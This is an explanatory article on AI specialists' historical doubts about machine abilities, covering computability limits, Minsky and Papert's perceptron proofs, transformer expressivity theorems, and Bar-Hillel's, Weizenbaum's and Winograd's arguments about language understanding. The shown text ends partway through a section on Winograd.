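# Doubts among AI specialists about what computers can do

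## What it means to doubt what computers can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as following a conversation, recognizing a face, planning a journey, or proving a theorem. Since the 1960s, some people in the field have argued that computers, or the leading method of the day, would fail at some of these tasks. A few of them had proofs, but more often they had built systems, watched them fail, and formed a view about why.

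Other people use these doubts to forecast AI. They argue that specialists, meaning people who have done research in AI or in a field that studies computation or learning, doubt that computers can do certain things, and that specialists are well placed to know. They conclude that the limit of what machines can do is uncertain and that a forecast of AI should reflect that.

AI specialists do have doubts, but not always about what computers can do. The computer scientist Nigel Ward, in *Insiders' Critiques of AI Methods*, collected essays published between 1981 and 1998, mostly by former AI researchers explaining why they had left. Most of these essays criticize how people were doing AI. Drew McDermott wrote about common pitfalls in the research, and Ward compared the AI approach to speech with the approaches of science and engineering. Someone could agree with all these criticisms and still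 expect a computer to match people at everything one day. The claim that specialists are well placed to judge has a similar gap, because a researcher who has spent ten years on a method knows where it fails but does not necessarily know what somebody else's method will do ten years later.

### Never, not this way, not by then

"Computers can't do that" may mean that no computer will ever do it, whatever its program, size or running time. This is a limit in principle. For example, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

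The speaker may instead mean that one class of systems will not do the task. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers, proved that a simple kind of neural network cannot tell whether a drawing is all in one piece if each of its detectors covers only a small patch of the page. An ordinary program that traces the lines can do this easily, so the limit applies to that kind of network, not to computers in general.

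The weakest claim a doubter can make is about a date. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. A colleague could have doubted that this would happen by 2000 and still expected it by 2020.

Each claim would take different evidence to refute. One working machine would refute "never", but it would refute "not this way" only if it used the method in question. Disputes over that can last a long time, because engineers change a method gradually until people no longer agree on whether it is the same one. "Not by 2000" is settled once that year arrives. Failure is weaker evidence than people tend to think, since thirty years without success is consistent with the task being impossible, everyone using the wrong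 method, or the computers being too small.

Turing had already met doubters who granted that machines could do everything mentioned so far but insisted that no one would ever make one do X, where X might be learning from experience, using words properly, or doing something really new. He thought they usually had no support for this beyond habit. They had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and had concluded without noticing that all machines must be like that. He traced many of the supposed limits to small memories, and noted that until fairly recently even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare. Specialists have seen far more machines than the public has, but they too have seen only those that exist so far.

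### Undecidable, intractable, or merely unbuilt

Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine from the text of any program whether it will finish or run forever. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published a short proof that this problem is undecidable in a letter to a journal.

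Suppose someone has written a program T that correctly reports whether any given program "stops" or "runs forever". Strachey uses T to build another program, P, which applies T to P itself. If T returns "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If T returns "runs forever", P stops at once. Either way, T is wrong about P. Anyone who had T could write P, so T cannot exist. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, later used a theorem-proving program to check a proof of this result, supplying it with definitions and intermediate steps.

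The result rules out a single program that is right about all programs, but one could still be right about nearly all the programs people write. Software tools already prove that certain Windows device drivers will always finish their work. The result also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could run it and see which happens. But a memory of a million on-off switches has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

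That kind of obstacle has its own name. A problem is intractable if a program could solve it in principle but would need time or memory that grows too fast with the size of the problem. Take a formula in logic built from statements that may each be true or false, and ask whether it comes out true in every case. The obvious method is to write a table with one row for each combination. With *n* statements the table has 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows, so each extra statement doubles the work. For a computer that checks a billion rows a second:

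| Statements | Rows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about a second |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 37 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | about 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would handle only about ten more statements in the same time. By contrast, a method whose work grows as *n*<sup>2</sup> would take ten thousand steps to handle a hundred statements.

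The table shows only that one method is hopeless, and a cleverer one might exist. Most computer scientists think that no method is fast on every formula, but this assumes that P and NP differ (roughly, that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve), which nobody has proved. Even if they are right, intractability concerns the hardest cases. The formulas that turn up in practice may be easy, or a good guess may be enough.

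Most doubts about AI instead concern the limit of a method, as with Minsky and Papert's network, or a gap in present engineering, such as too little memory, too little data, a robot hand with too few sensors, or a program nobody has written yet. Turing's thousand digits were an engineering gap. To an observer at the time, an engineering gap looks the same as a limit in principle, because the machine fails in both cases.

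### Whether the limits bind brains too

If brains are physical computers, undecidability and intractability apply to them too, so neither can explain why people would be able to do something that machines cannot. Whether brains are physical computers is still unsettled, though many writers think a result from the 1930s settled it.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each set out to define exactly what a person can work out by rote. Such a procedure consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and requires only paper and pencil, with no insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape for memory, can carry out any such procedure. There is strong evidence for the thesis, because Church's definition, Turing's, and several later ones look very different but all describe exactly the same set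 of calculable functions.

The thesis implies that a clerk with unlimited paper and patience could not solve the halting problem by rote either, but it does not imply that everything a brain does is work by rote. Church and Turing's arguments do not show that machines can ultimately do any intelligent thing that humans do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), though the inventor Ray Kurzweil draws that conclusion from the thesis in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*. Whether a Turing machine could simulate every finite physical system, including brains, to any desired accuracy is an open question about the laws of physics. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini came to much the same view in *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy*, arguing that it is an empirical hypothesis that minds work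 by computation, and that the thesis does not support it.

To call a problem intractable, one must also assume that no physical device is dramatically faster than an ordinary computer. That too is an empirical matter, and researchers dispute whether quantum computers are an exception.

The hypothesis is still reasonable. *Computation and the Brain* points out that brains seem to run on cause and effect, and in that abstract sense a Turing machine could mimic them, though this reveals little about how they work. Anyone who accepts that a machine could mimic brains has to be careful with impossibility proofs. For example, people recognize faces in a fraction of a second. If someone proves that recognizing faces is intractable in general, then people must be solving only the easier cases that arise in life or settling for approximate answers, and a machine could do the same. Such a proof shows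 a lasting human advantage only if one can also name something that brains do and computers cannot.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose, both outsiders to AI, thought they had found something that people can do and machines cannot. Lucas began *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) by saying that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that minds are not machines. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to take any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system". If the system is consistent, the sentence is unprovable in it, and therefore true. A machine that turns out theorems corresponds to such a system, so it can never produce its own Gödel sentence, but Lucas argued that a person can see that the sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's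 *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that adding the sentence to the machine only makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. But to see that the sentence is true, a person must first see that the system is consistent, and nobody can do that for every system, least of all for one as complicated as a mind. There is wide consensus that the argument fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, and drop the contradictions when they notice them. But a program can also make mistakes and correct them. Neither people nor useful programs are consistent, all-knowing provers, and Turing had made this point before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot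 also be intelligent". In a talk from about 1951, later printed as *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1996), he expected machines that simulate the mind closely to "make mistakes at times".

### How a neural network learns, and what a language model is

Most of the recent doubts concern neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To read a handwritten digit, the network takes in the picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. Simple units, arranged in layers, multiply the numbers they receive by their weights, add up the results and each pass a new number to the next layer. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest output.

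At first the network's weights are random, and so are its answers. To train it, a program gives it an example, such as a picture of a 7, and measures how far the output is from "7". The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to shrink the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with a great many pictures. Nobody writes a rule for recognizing a 7. The important test uses pictures that were not in the training set. Doing well on those is called generalization, and doubters have often denied that networks would generalize well enough.

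A large language model is a neural network that does this with text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the passage so far is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3. The next word in the passage is "Paris", so training adjusts the weights to make that probability a little higher. To generate text, the software picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

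Developers usually train the model further, on good examples of following instructions and on problems with checkable answers. If this training gets the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, people call it a reasoning model. Developers may also put the model inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it memory, tools such as a calculator, or a way to act during a task.

All this makes the doubts harder to assess than they were for older programs. Specialists can't read a network's abilities from its code, so they have to prove something about the whole class of networks or run tests. Test results date quickly because developers keep scaling, which means using more data, computation and parameters while keeping the method much the same. A failure in one year's model may therefore come from the method or only from the model's size. And if a model fails at long multiplication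 but passes with a calculator in its harness, a doubter and a believer can both claim to be right unless they agreed beforehand on what they were testing.

### Which doubts anyone can check

Many doubts can never be judged right or wrong. No result can disprove "Machines will never really understand," because the person who said it can always decide that the result was not real understanding. Learning from past doubts requires a specialist doubter, because the argument depends on expertise; a task described clearly enough that two people could agree on whether a machine had done it; and enough evidence of what machines did later to compare with the doubt.

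Minsky and Papert, who doubted what simple networks could do, meet these conditions. So does Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation who came to doubt that fully automatic, high-quality translation was possible. Roboticists who have doubted machines' ability to handle objects also qualify, as do researchers who have more recently named particular tests of learning, prediction or planning that they expected language models to fail. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, probably the most famous doubter, wrote from outside the field and is useful mainly as a comparison.

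Doubts that are precise and well known enough to check may not be typical of what researchers expect in private, and surveys are a better guide to those expectations. Choosing well-known doubts may also favor those that proved wrong, because people enjoy retelling the story of an expert who said a machine would never do something shortly before one did.

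## Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons

Minsky and Papert stated their doubt about the perceptron as theorems, so it is unusually easy to check. The perceptron was a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented to the press in 1958 with support from the US Navy.

A perceptron takes its input from a grid of light sensors, each of which is on or off. Behind the grid is a layer of detectors, each of which has fixed connections to some of the sensors and either fires or doesn't. An output unit multiplies each detector's signal by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training changes only the output unit's weights. The machine that Rosenblatt's team built had 400 sensors, 512 detectors and 8 output units, and no detector had connections to more than 40 sensors, as the sociologist Olazaran recounts in *Historical Sociology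 of Neural Network Research* (1991).

That machine had not been built by the time of the press demonstration, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer. The simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Times article that reported Rosenblatt saying it would be the first device to think as the human brain does. Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work, where he wrote that a simple perceptron classed two pictures together only if they covered much the same sensors, so it could not class a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape.

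Rosenblatt had a guarantee that if any set of weights lets a perceptron perform a task, the training procedure will find one. This left open which tasks have such weights. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question, and they began to work it out. Their book *Perceptrons* followed in 1969.

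### Four conditions that contradict one another

The smallest failure involves two inputs. "Exclusive or", or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take a unit with inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and threshold *θ*, which outputs 1 when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*. To compute XOR, it has to meet four conditions:

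| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *θ* |

Adding *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ* to *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ* gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is at least 0, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, and so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*. But the bottom row requires *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *θ*, so no weights can satisfy every row, however long the training lasts.

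The same contradiction arises with a drawing of three long horizontal lines, one above another. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one, and a stroke at the right end does the same. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is separate. The drawing is connected exactly when the two strokes go in opposite directions, which is XOR again.

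If each detector covers only a small patch of the page, none covers both ends, so the output unit adds a contribution from the left end, one from the right end and a constant amount from the middle. The same four conditions then apply, and they again contradict one another. Minsky and Papert used four figures in this way to prove that perceptrons with such detectors cannot recognize connectedness.

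### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert got a stronger result by limiting how many points each detector depends on, while letting those points lie anywhere. The order of a yes-or-no property is the smallest number *k* for which some perceptron can compute the property with detectors that each depend on at most *k* points. XOR has order 2, because it needs a detector that depends on both inputs. Convexity has order 3 at most, though it seems to concern the whole figure. A figure is convex if the midpoint of every two of its points is also in the figure, so each detector need only check two points and their midpoint.

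Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, has the highest possible order: *n*, the number of points on the grid. This means at least one detector must be connected to every point. To prove this, Minsky and Papert first show that they need only consider detectors that fire when all their points are black. Rearranging the points does not change parity, so they can average the weights over every rearrangement of the grid and still have a working perceptron. Its total now depends only on the number of black points, *m*. If no detector is connected to more than *k* points, the total is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. As *m* goes from 0 to *n*, the right answer flips at every step, so the polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can do that at most *k* times, so *k* is at least *n*.

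Even with a detector that takes input from every sensor, the weights are impractically large. If the totals for odd and even figures must stay at least 2 apart, a perceptron with 400 sensors and detectors of this kind needs a weight larger than 2<sup>400</sup>, or about 10<sup>120</sup>.

Connectedness has no finite order. However many points each detector may examine, a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is connected if the grid is large enough. In a grid with 2*m* + 1 rows of 4*m*<sup>2</sup> squares, where every odd-numbered row is black and the *m* even-numbered rows vary, the figure is connected exactly when each even-numbered row has at least one black square joining the black rows on either side.

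Averaging again turns the perceptron's total into a polynomial, now in the numbers of black squares in the *m* varying rows. Minsky and Papert then set the number in the *i*th of these rows to (*t* − (2*i* − 1))<sup>2</sup> and let *t* run from 0 to 2*m*. Exactly one row is empty when *t* is odd, which disconnects the figure, and no row is empty when *t* is even, so the figure is connected. The correct answer therefore changes 2*m* times, but the polynomial has degree at most 2*k* in *t*, so *k*, the largest number of squares any detector looks at, must be at least *m*. On a grid of 21 rows of 400 squares, some detector must look at ten squares or more, and this minimum grows without limit as the grid grows.

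Minsky and Papert's theorems still stand, although one proof needed repair. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 2009) amended their argument that two properties of order 1 can combine, through "and" or "or", into a property of arbitrarily high order.

People cannot judge parity or connectedness at a glance, though an ordinary program can do both easily. In a 1970 review of the book, David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, wrote that nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that it is virtually impossible to tell by looking which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception, so the perceptron's failure at these tasks was not a serious problem for him. It mattered more to anyone who hoped the perceptron would become a general-purpose machine.

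### The judgment they did not prove

All of these theorems concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgment about machines with several layers, that "the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in many layers.

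Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output is enough to compute XOR. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output unit fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not. Researchers knew about such networks by the early 1960s but did not know how to train them. When the output is wrong, it is not obvious which hidden unit caused the error, and because each unit is simply on or off, its output does not show which way to adjust its weights.

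Backpropagation made many-layered networks trainable in the 1980s. It uses calculus to trace the error backward from the output, one layer at a time, which is possible because the network's units have outputs that rise smoothly.

Hidden units can compute parity too, and a formula in Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper shows how. A network with *n* inputs needs *n* hidden units, with unit *j* firing when at least *j* inputs are on, and output weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Three active inputs produce 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four produce 0. Every hidden unit is connected to every input, as the theorem requires. The theorem still holds, but it no longer matters much, because the designers of later networks did not limit how many inputs a hidden unit could have, and they trained the hidden units as well.

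Minsky never quite gave up the unproved part of his and Papert's argument. In an undated online comment under his name, he correctly said that backpropagation had refuted none of the theorems. He also guessed, admitting he had no decent proof, that a network without loops would need about as many layers as the picture has points in order to recognize connectedness.

A network could tell whether all the black squares in a picture of 10,000 squares are connected using about thirty layers, rather than 10,000. The first layer has a unit for every pair of squares, which fires if the two are black neighbors. The next two layers work out which squares are connected by a path of up to two steps, the two after that do the same for four steps, and each further pair of layers doubles the length again. Fourteen doublings cover every possible path. Each doubling would need about a trillion units, however,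 which makes the network wildly impractical.

### Whether the book killed neural networks

The usual account is that *Perceptrons* stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. Minsky himself gave this account in 1981, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book and that the book ended them.

The dates Olazaran collected do not fit this account very well. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main neural network groups, had moved on to adaptive antennas and telephone systems a few years before the book came out. A team at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network machine in 1966 and took up robotics. Rosenblatt carried on until his death in 1971, but Marvin Denicoff, who helped to fund AI research at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Growth in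 American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and sponsors increasingly wanted applications.

However, the arguments were influential before the book was published. Minsky had been making them since the late 1950s, often in public quarrels with Rosenblatt, an old schoolmate. Olazaran thinks they had already done damage by the mid-1960s and that the book was the final push.

Money was part of the quarrel. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to some hostility behind the research and a feeling that perceptrons were wasting funds. He also told the story of the dispute as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for money from "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency. He and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, most of the agency's AI money went to Stanford and to MIT, where Minsky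 and Papert worked. Denicoff put the Navy office's grants at $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon agency could give hundreds of thousands or even millions.

In the official history of the debate, the theorems had shown neural networks to be a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, traced that interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers with explicit symbols and rules, whose proponents needed to justify their position.

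Olazaran's argument is persuasive about how people came to read the book, but less so about why neural networks stalled, because his approach assumes from the start that technical merit cannot settle a scientific controversy. Several groups had tried to train many-layered networks in the 1960s, and none had found a good general method. A larger grant might have helped, but Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Navy, doubted it because adequate hardware did not exist either. The revival in the 1980s came with a training method and much faster computers, while the theorems stayed the same.

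### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Researchers are now proving similar theorems about large language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through parts called attention heads. Each head scores the other positions for relevance and averages their information, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The number of layers is fixed, so a text of a million tokens passes through as many layers as a text of ten. This makes a transformer fast, but it limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing the next token.

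In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity for inputs of every length if each head attends only to its single highest-scoring position. Heads in practical models average over positions instead. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer with such heads in 2022 that does compute parity.

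William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a bound that also covers averaging heads. They assumed that the number of digits in the network's calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) calls the log-precision setting. For a million tokens, this is about 20 binary digits, or a small multiple of that. In one pass, such a transformer can do no more than a class of circuits called TC<sup>0</sup>. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and majority vote.

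These circuits can compute parity, but they probably cannot follow five cups through a long list of rearrangements and report where each one ends up. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. So the best-known practical consequence of the bound on transformers depends on a conjecture, even though the bound itself has been proved.

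Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey many such results and warn that small choices, such as the kind of attention or the numerical precision, can change them significantly. The theorems also allow inputs of any length, though every real model has a maximum. They show that a fixed network must fail on some long enough input, but usually don't establish whether inputs of that length occur in practice.

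In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved a result very close to Minsky and Papert's. They showed that a transformer consisting only of one layer of attention heads needs exactly *k* heads to compute the parity of *k* bits, however precise its numbers and however wide its layer. The output of each head is a fraction, and each term in its numerator and denominator depends on at most one input bit. Clearing the fractions for *k* heads leaves a polynomial whose terms each involve at most *k* bits. If the input has *k* + 1 bits, every term misses at least one. Flipping the missing bit changes the parity but not the term, so everything cancels when one adds up the polynomial over all inputs, counting odd ones as negative. A network that computed parity would give a sum above zero, so *k* heads cannot compute the parity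 of *k* + 1 bits.

### Written steps

These limits apply to a single pass through the network, but a language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass, over a longer text, for each token. To find the parity of a thousand bits, it can write "odd" or "even" after each bit. Each step is then an XOR of two inputs, the last word written and the next bit. For the cups, it can write down the new arrangement after each move.

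How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. In the log-precision setting, Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) gives roughly these answers for an input of length *n*:

| Written steps | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No more than TC<sup>0</sup> circuits |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little more: only problems that need very little memory |
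| About *n* | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading, including parity and the cups |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> | 1,000,000 | With large enough powers, every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found much the same pattern with a fixed number of digits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A logarithmic number of steps added almost nothing, while a number proportional to the input's length was enough for the cups. A transformer can also get more steps without writing, by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a looped network can match any deterministic computation done in writing, using the same number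 of rounds.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) partly addresses this concern for parity, deriving a much better guarantee for learning the task with intermediate steps than without them. Experiments are needed to show how well actual reasoning models do on long problems.

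A forecaster can therefore usefully ask what an impossibility proof assumes and how hard that would be to change. Minsky and Papert assumed a single layer of trainable weights, and a good way of training more layers did not catch on until the 1980s. The one-pass theorems assume that a model does a fixed amount of computation before it answers. That was much easier to change, and developers were already getting models to write out their steps when Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power this adds.

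## Bar-Hillel, Weizenbaum and Winograd on understanding language

Minsky and Papert argued from theorems. The best-known early argument that computers could not translate rested instead on a sentence of six words.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, began working on machine translation at MIT in May 1951. He recalled in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that a year later he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year. Many of them thought a working system was close.

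Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion. Computers could already turn Russian into something an expert could make sense of, but researchers had solved the easy problems first. He argued that a machine working alone would not translate as well as the average qualified translator, "not only in the near future but altogether". He was happy for a machine to produce drafts for a human editor, and wanted research to aim at that.

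### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. If the target language has a different word for each, a translator has to choose, and anyone who knows English well automatically chooses the playpen.

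Grammar doesn't help, because both kinds of pen are nouns, and a dictionary lists both. Looking for related words nearby doesn't work either. A program that did this would correctly choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field, thought that an ambiguous word's meaning would become clear if one could see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers, who know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. The story contains none of this information.

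His colleagues first asked why a machine could not have this knowledge too. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine doing the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it draw the inferences a person would in the same circumstances.

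Bar-Hillel was right that translators sometimes need to know about the world as well as about words, but the rest of his argument is much weaker. Nobody in 1960 knew how to give a machine that knowledge, and from this he concluded that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen". He treated an unsolved engineering problem almost as a limit in principle. Elsewhere in the survey, he did allow for one possibility, writing that machines would never consistently translate well unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". However, he expected little from statistics and complained that researchers wasted time collecting them.

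Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress was misleading. Suppose the possible English equivalents of the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence allow tens of thousands of combinations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four reduces these to 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81. The remaining words are the hard ones, so the program has done less of the work than this reduction suggests. He thought the last 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent would never be achieved.

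Other specialists came to agree. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that a small but apparently growing minority thought machines working alone would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation at Harvard, broadly accepted his critique. In the mid-1960s a report from the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that machine translation would not succeed with existing techniques, and most large projects ended.

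### ELIZA and what computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked instead how little analysis a program could do and still convince someone that it was holding an intelligent conversation. His program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, played a psychotherapist because people expect a therapist's replies to be indirect and to have a purpose.

One of ELIZA's rules matches "I am" followed by any words, and replies "How long have you been" followed by the same words. "I am very lonely" gets the reply "How long have you been very lonely", and "I am therefore I think" gets "How long have you been therefore you think". Another rule answers any sentence containing "mother" with a request to hear more about the user's family. Winograd (1974) pointed out in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that it does this even for "The prince's mother is the queen". He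 warned that people read their own ideas of understanding into what a program prints.

Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people treated his program ELIZA as if it understood them. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people understand one another partly because they have bodies, childhoods and families, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. This is a claim about ability, but it is too vague to test. His main claim was moral. He granted that computers could make the decisions of a judge or a psychiatrist, and might even get some of them right, but he said they ought not to, because they would reach those decisions on grounds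 that no human being should accept. Greater accuracy would not refute this claim, so it is not evidence of what computers cannot do.

One doubt in the book can be checked against later events. Weizenbaum expected a machine that recognized speech to be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford it, but ordinary phones now recognize speech.

### SHRDLU's table of blocks

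Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Unlike ELIZA, which contained no information about any subject, SHRDLU contained nearly complete information about a very small one, a simulated table with colored blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm. A person typed commands and questions in English, and the program moved the objects on a screen and typed replies.

*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long conversation with SHRDLU. The user tells the program that he owns nothing that supports a pyramid, and later asks whether he owns the box. The program answers no, because the box supports whatever is inside it, and there is a pyramid inside.

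SHRDLU also used facts about the table to work out grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. The program first took "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object. Before going further, it searched its records for a blue pyramid on a block. It found none, so it instead took "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it. The program was using the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel had said a translator needs.

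But Winograd had written all of that knowledge by hand. His procedure for "grasp" checked whether the arm could move the object, was already holding it, or first had to put something else down. He could write such a procedure for every idea that mattered on a table of blocks. He had chosen the table because he thought it foolish, at that stage, to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation.

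Winograd showed how much knowledge a reader may need with another sentence, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a reader must know that nobody mends a bottle with tools, that nobody polishes a table that has just broken, and that spilled Coke can damage wood. The reader must also guess that the speaker mentioned the accident to explain the request. The list of such requirements has no obvious end. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules touched "only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

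This is the problem of common-sense knowledge. People rely on an enormous number of facts too obvious to mention, and programs lacked them. The most determined attempt to write them down was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His staff entered tens of millions of statements and rules over almost four decades. Cyc was useful in some specialized applications, but it never gave a computer a general command of language. Bar-Hillel was right to be pessimistic about the encyclopedia for as long as people had to write it.

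### How Winograd changed his mind

At Stanford, Winograd met Fernando Flores, who had served in Salvador Allende's government in Chile and spent three years in prison after the coup. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd recalled that Flores gave him a book on the philosophy of science, and that their conversations about it grew into a paper and then a book.

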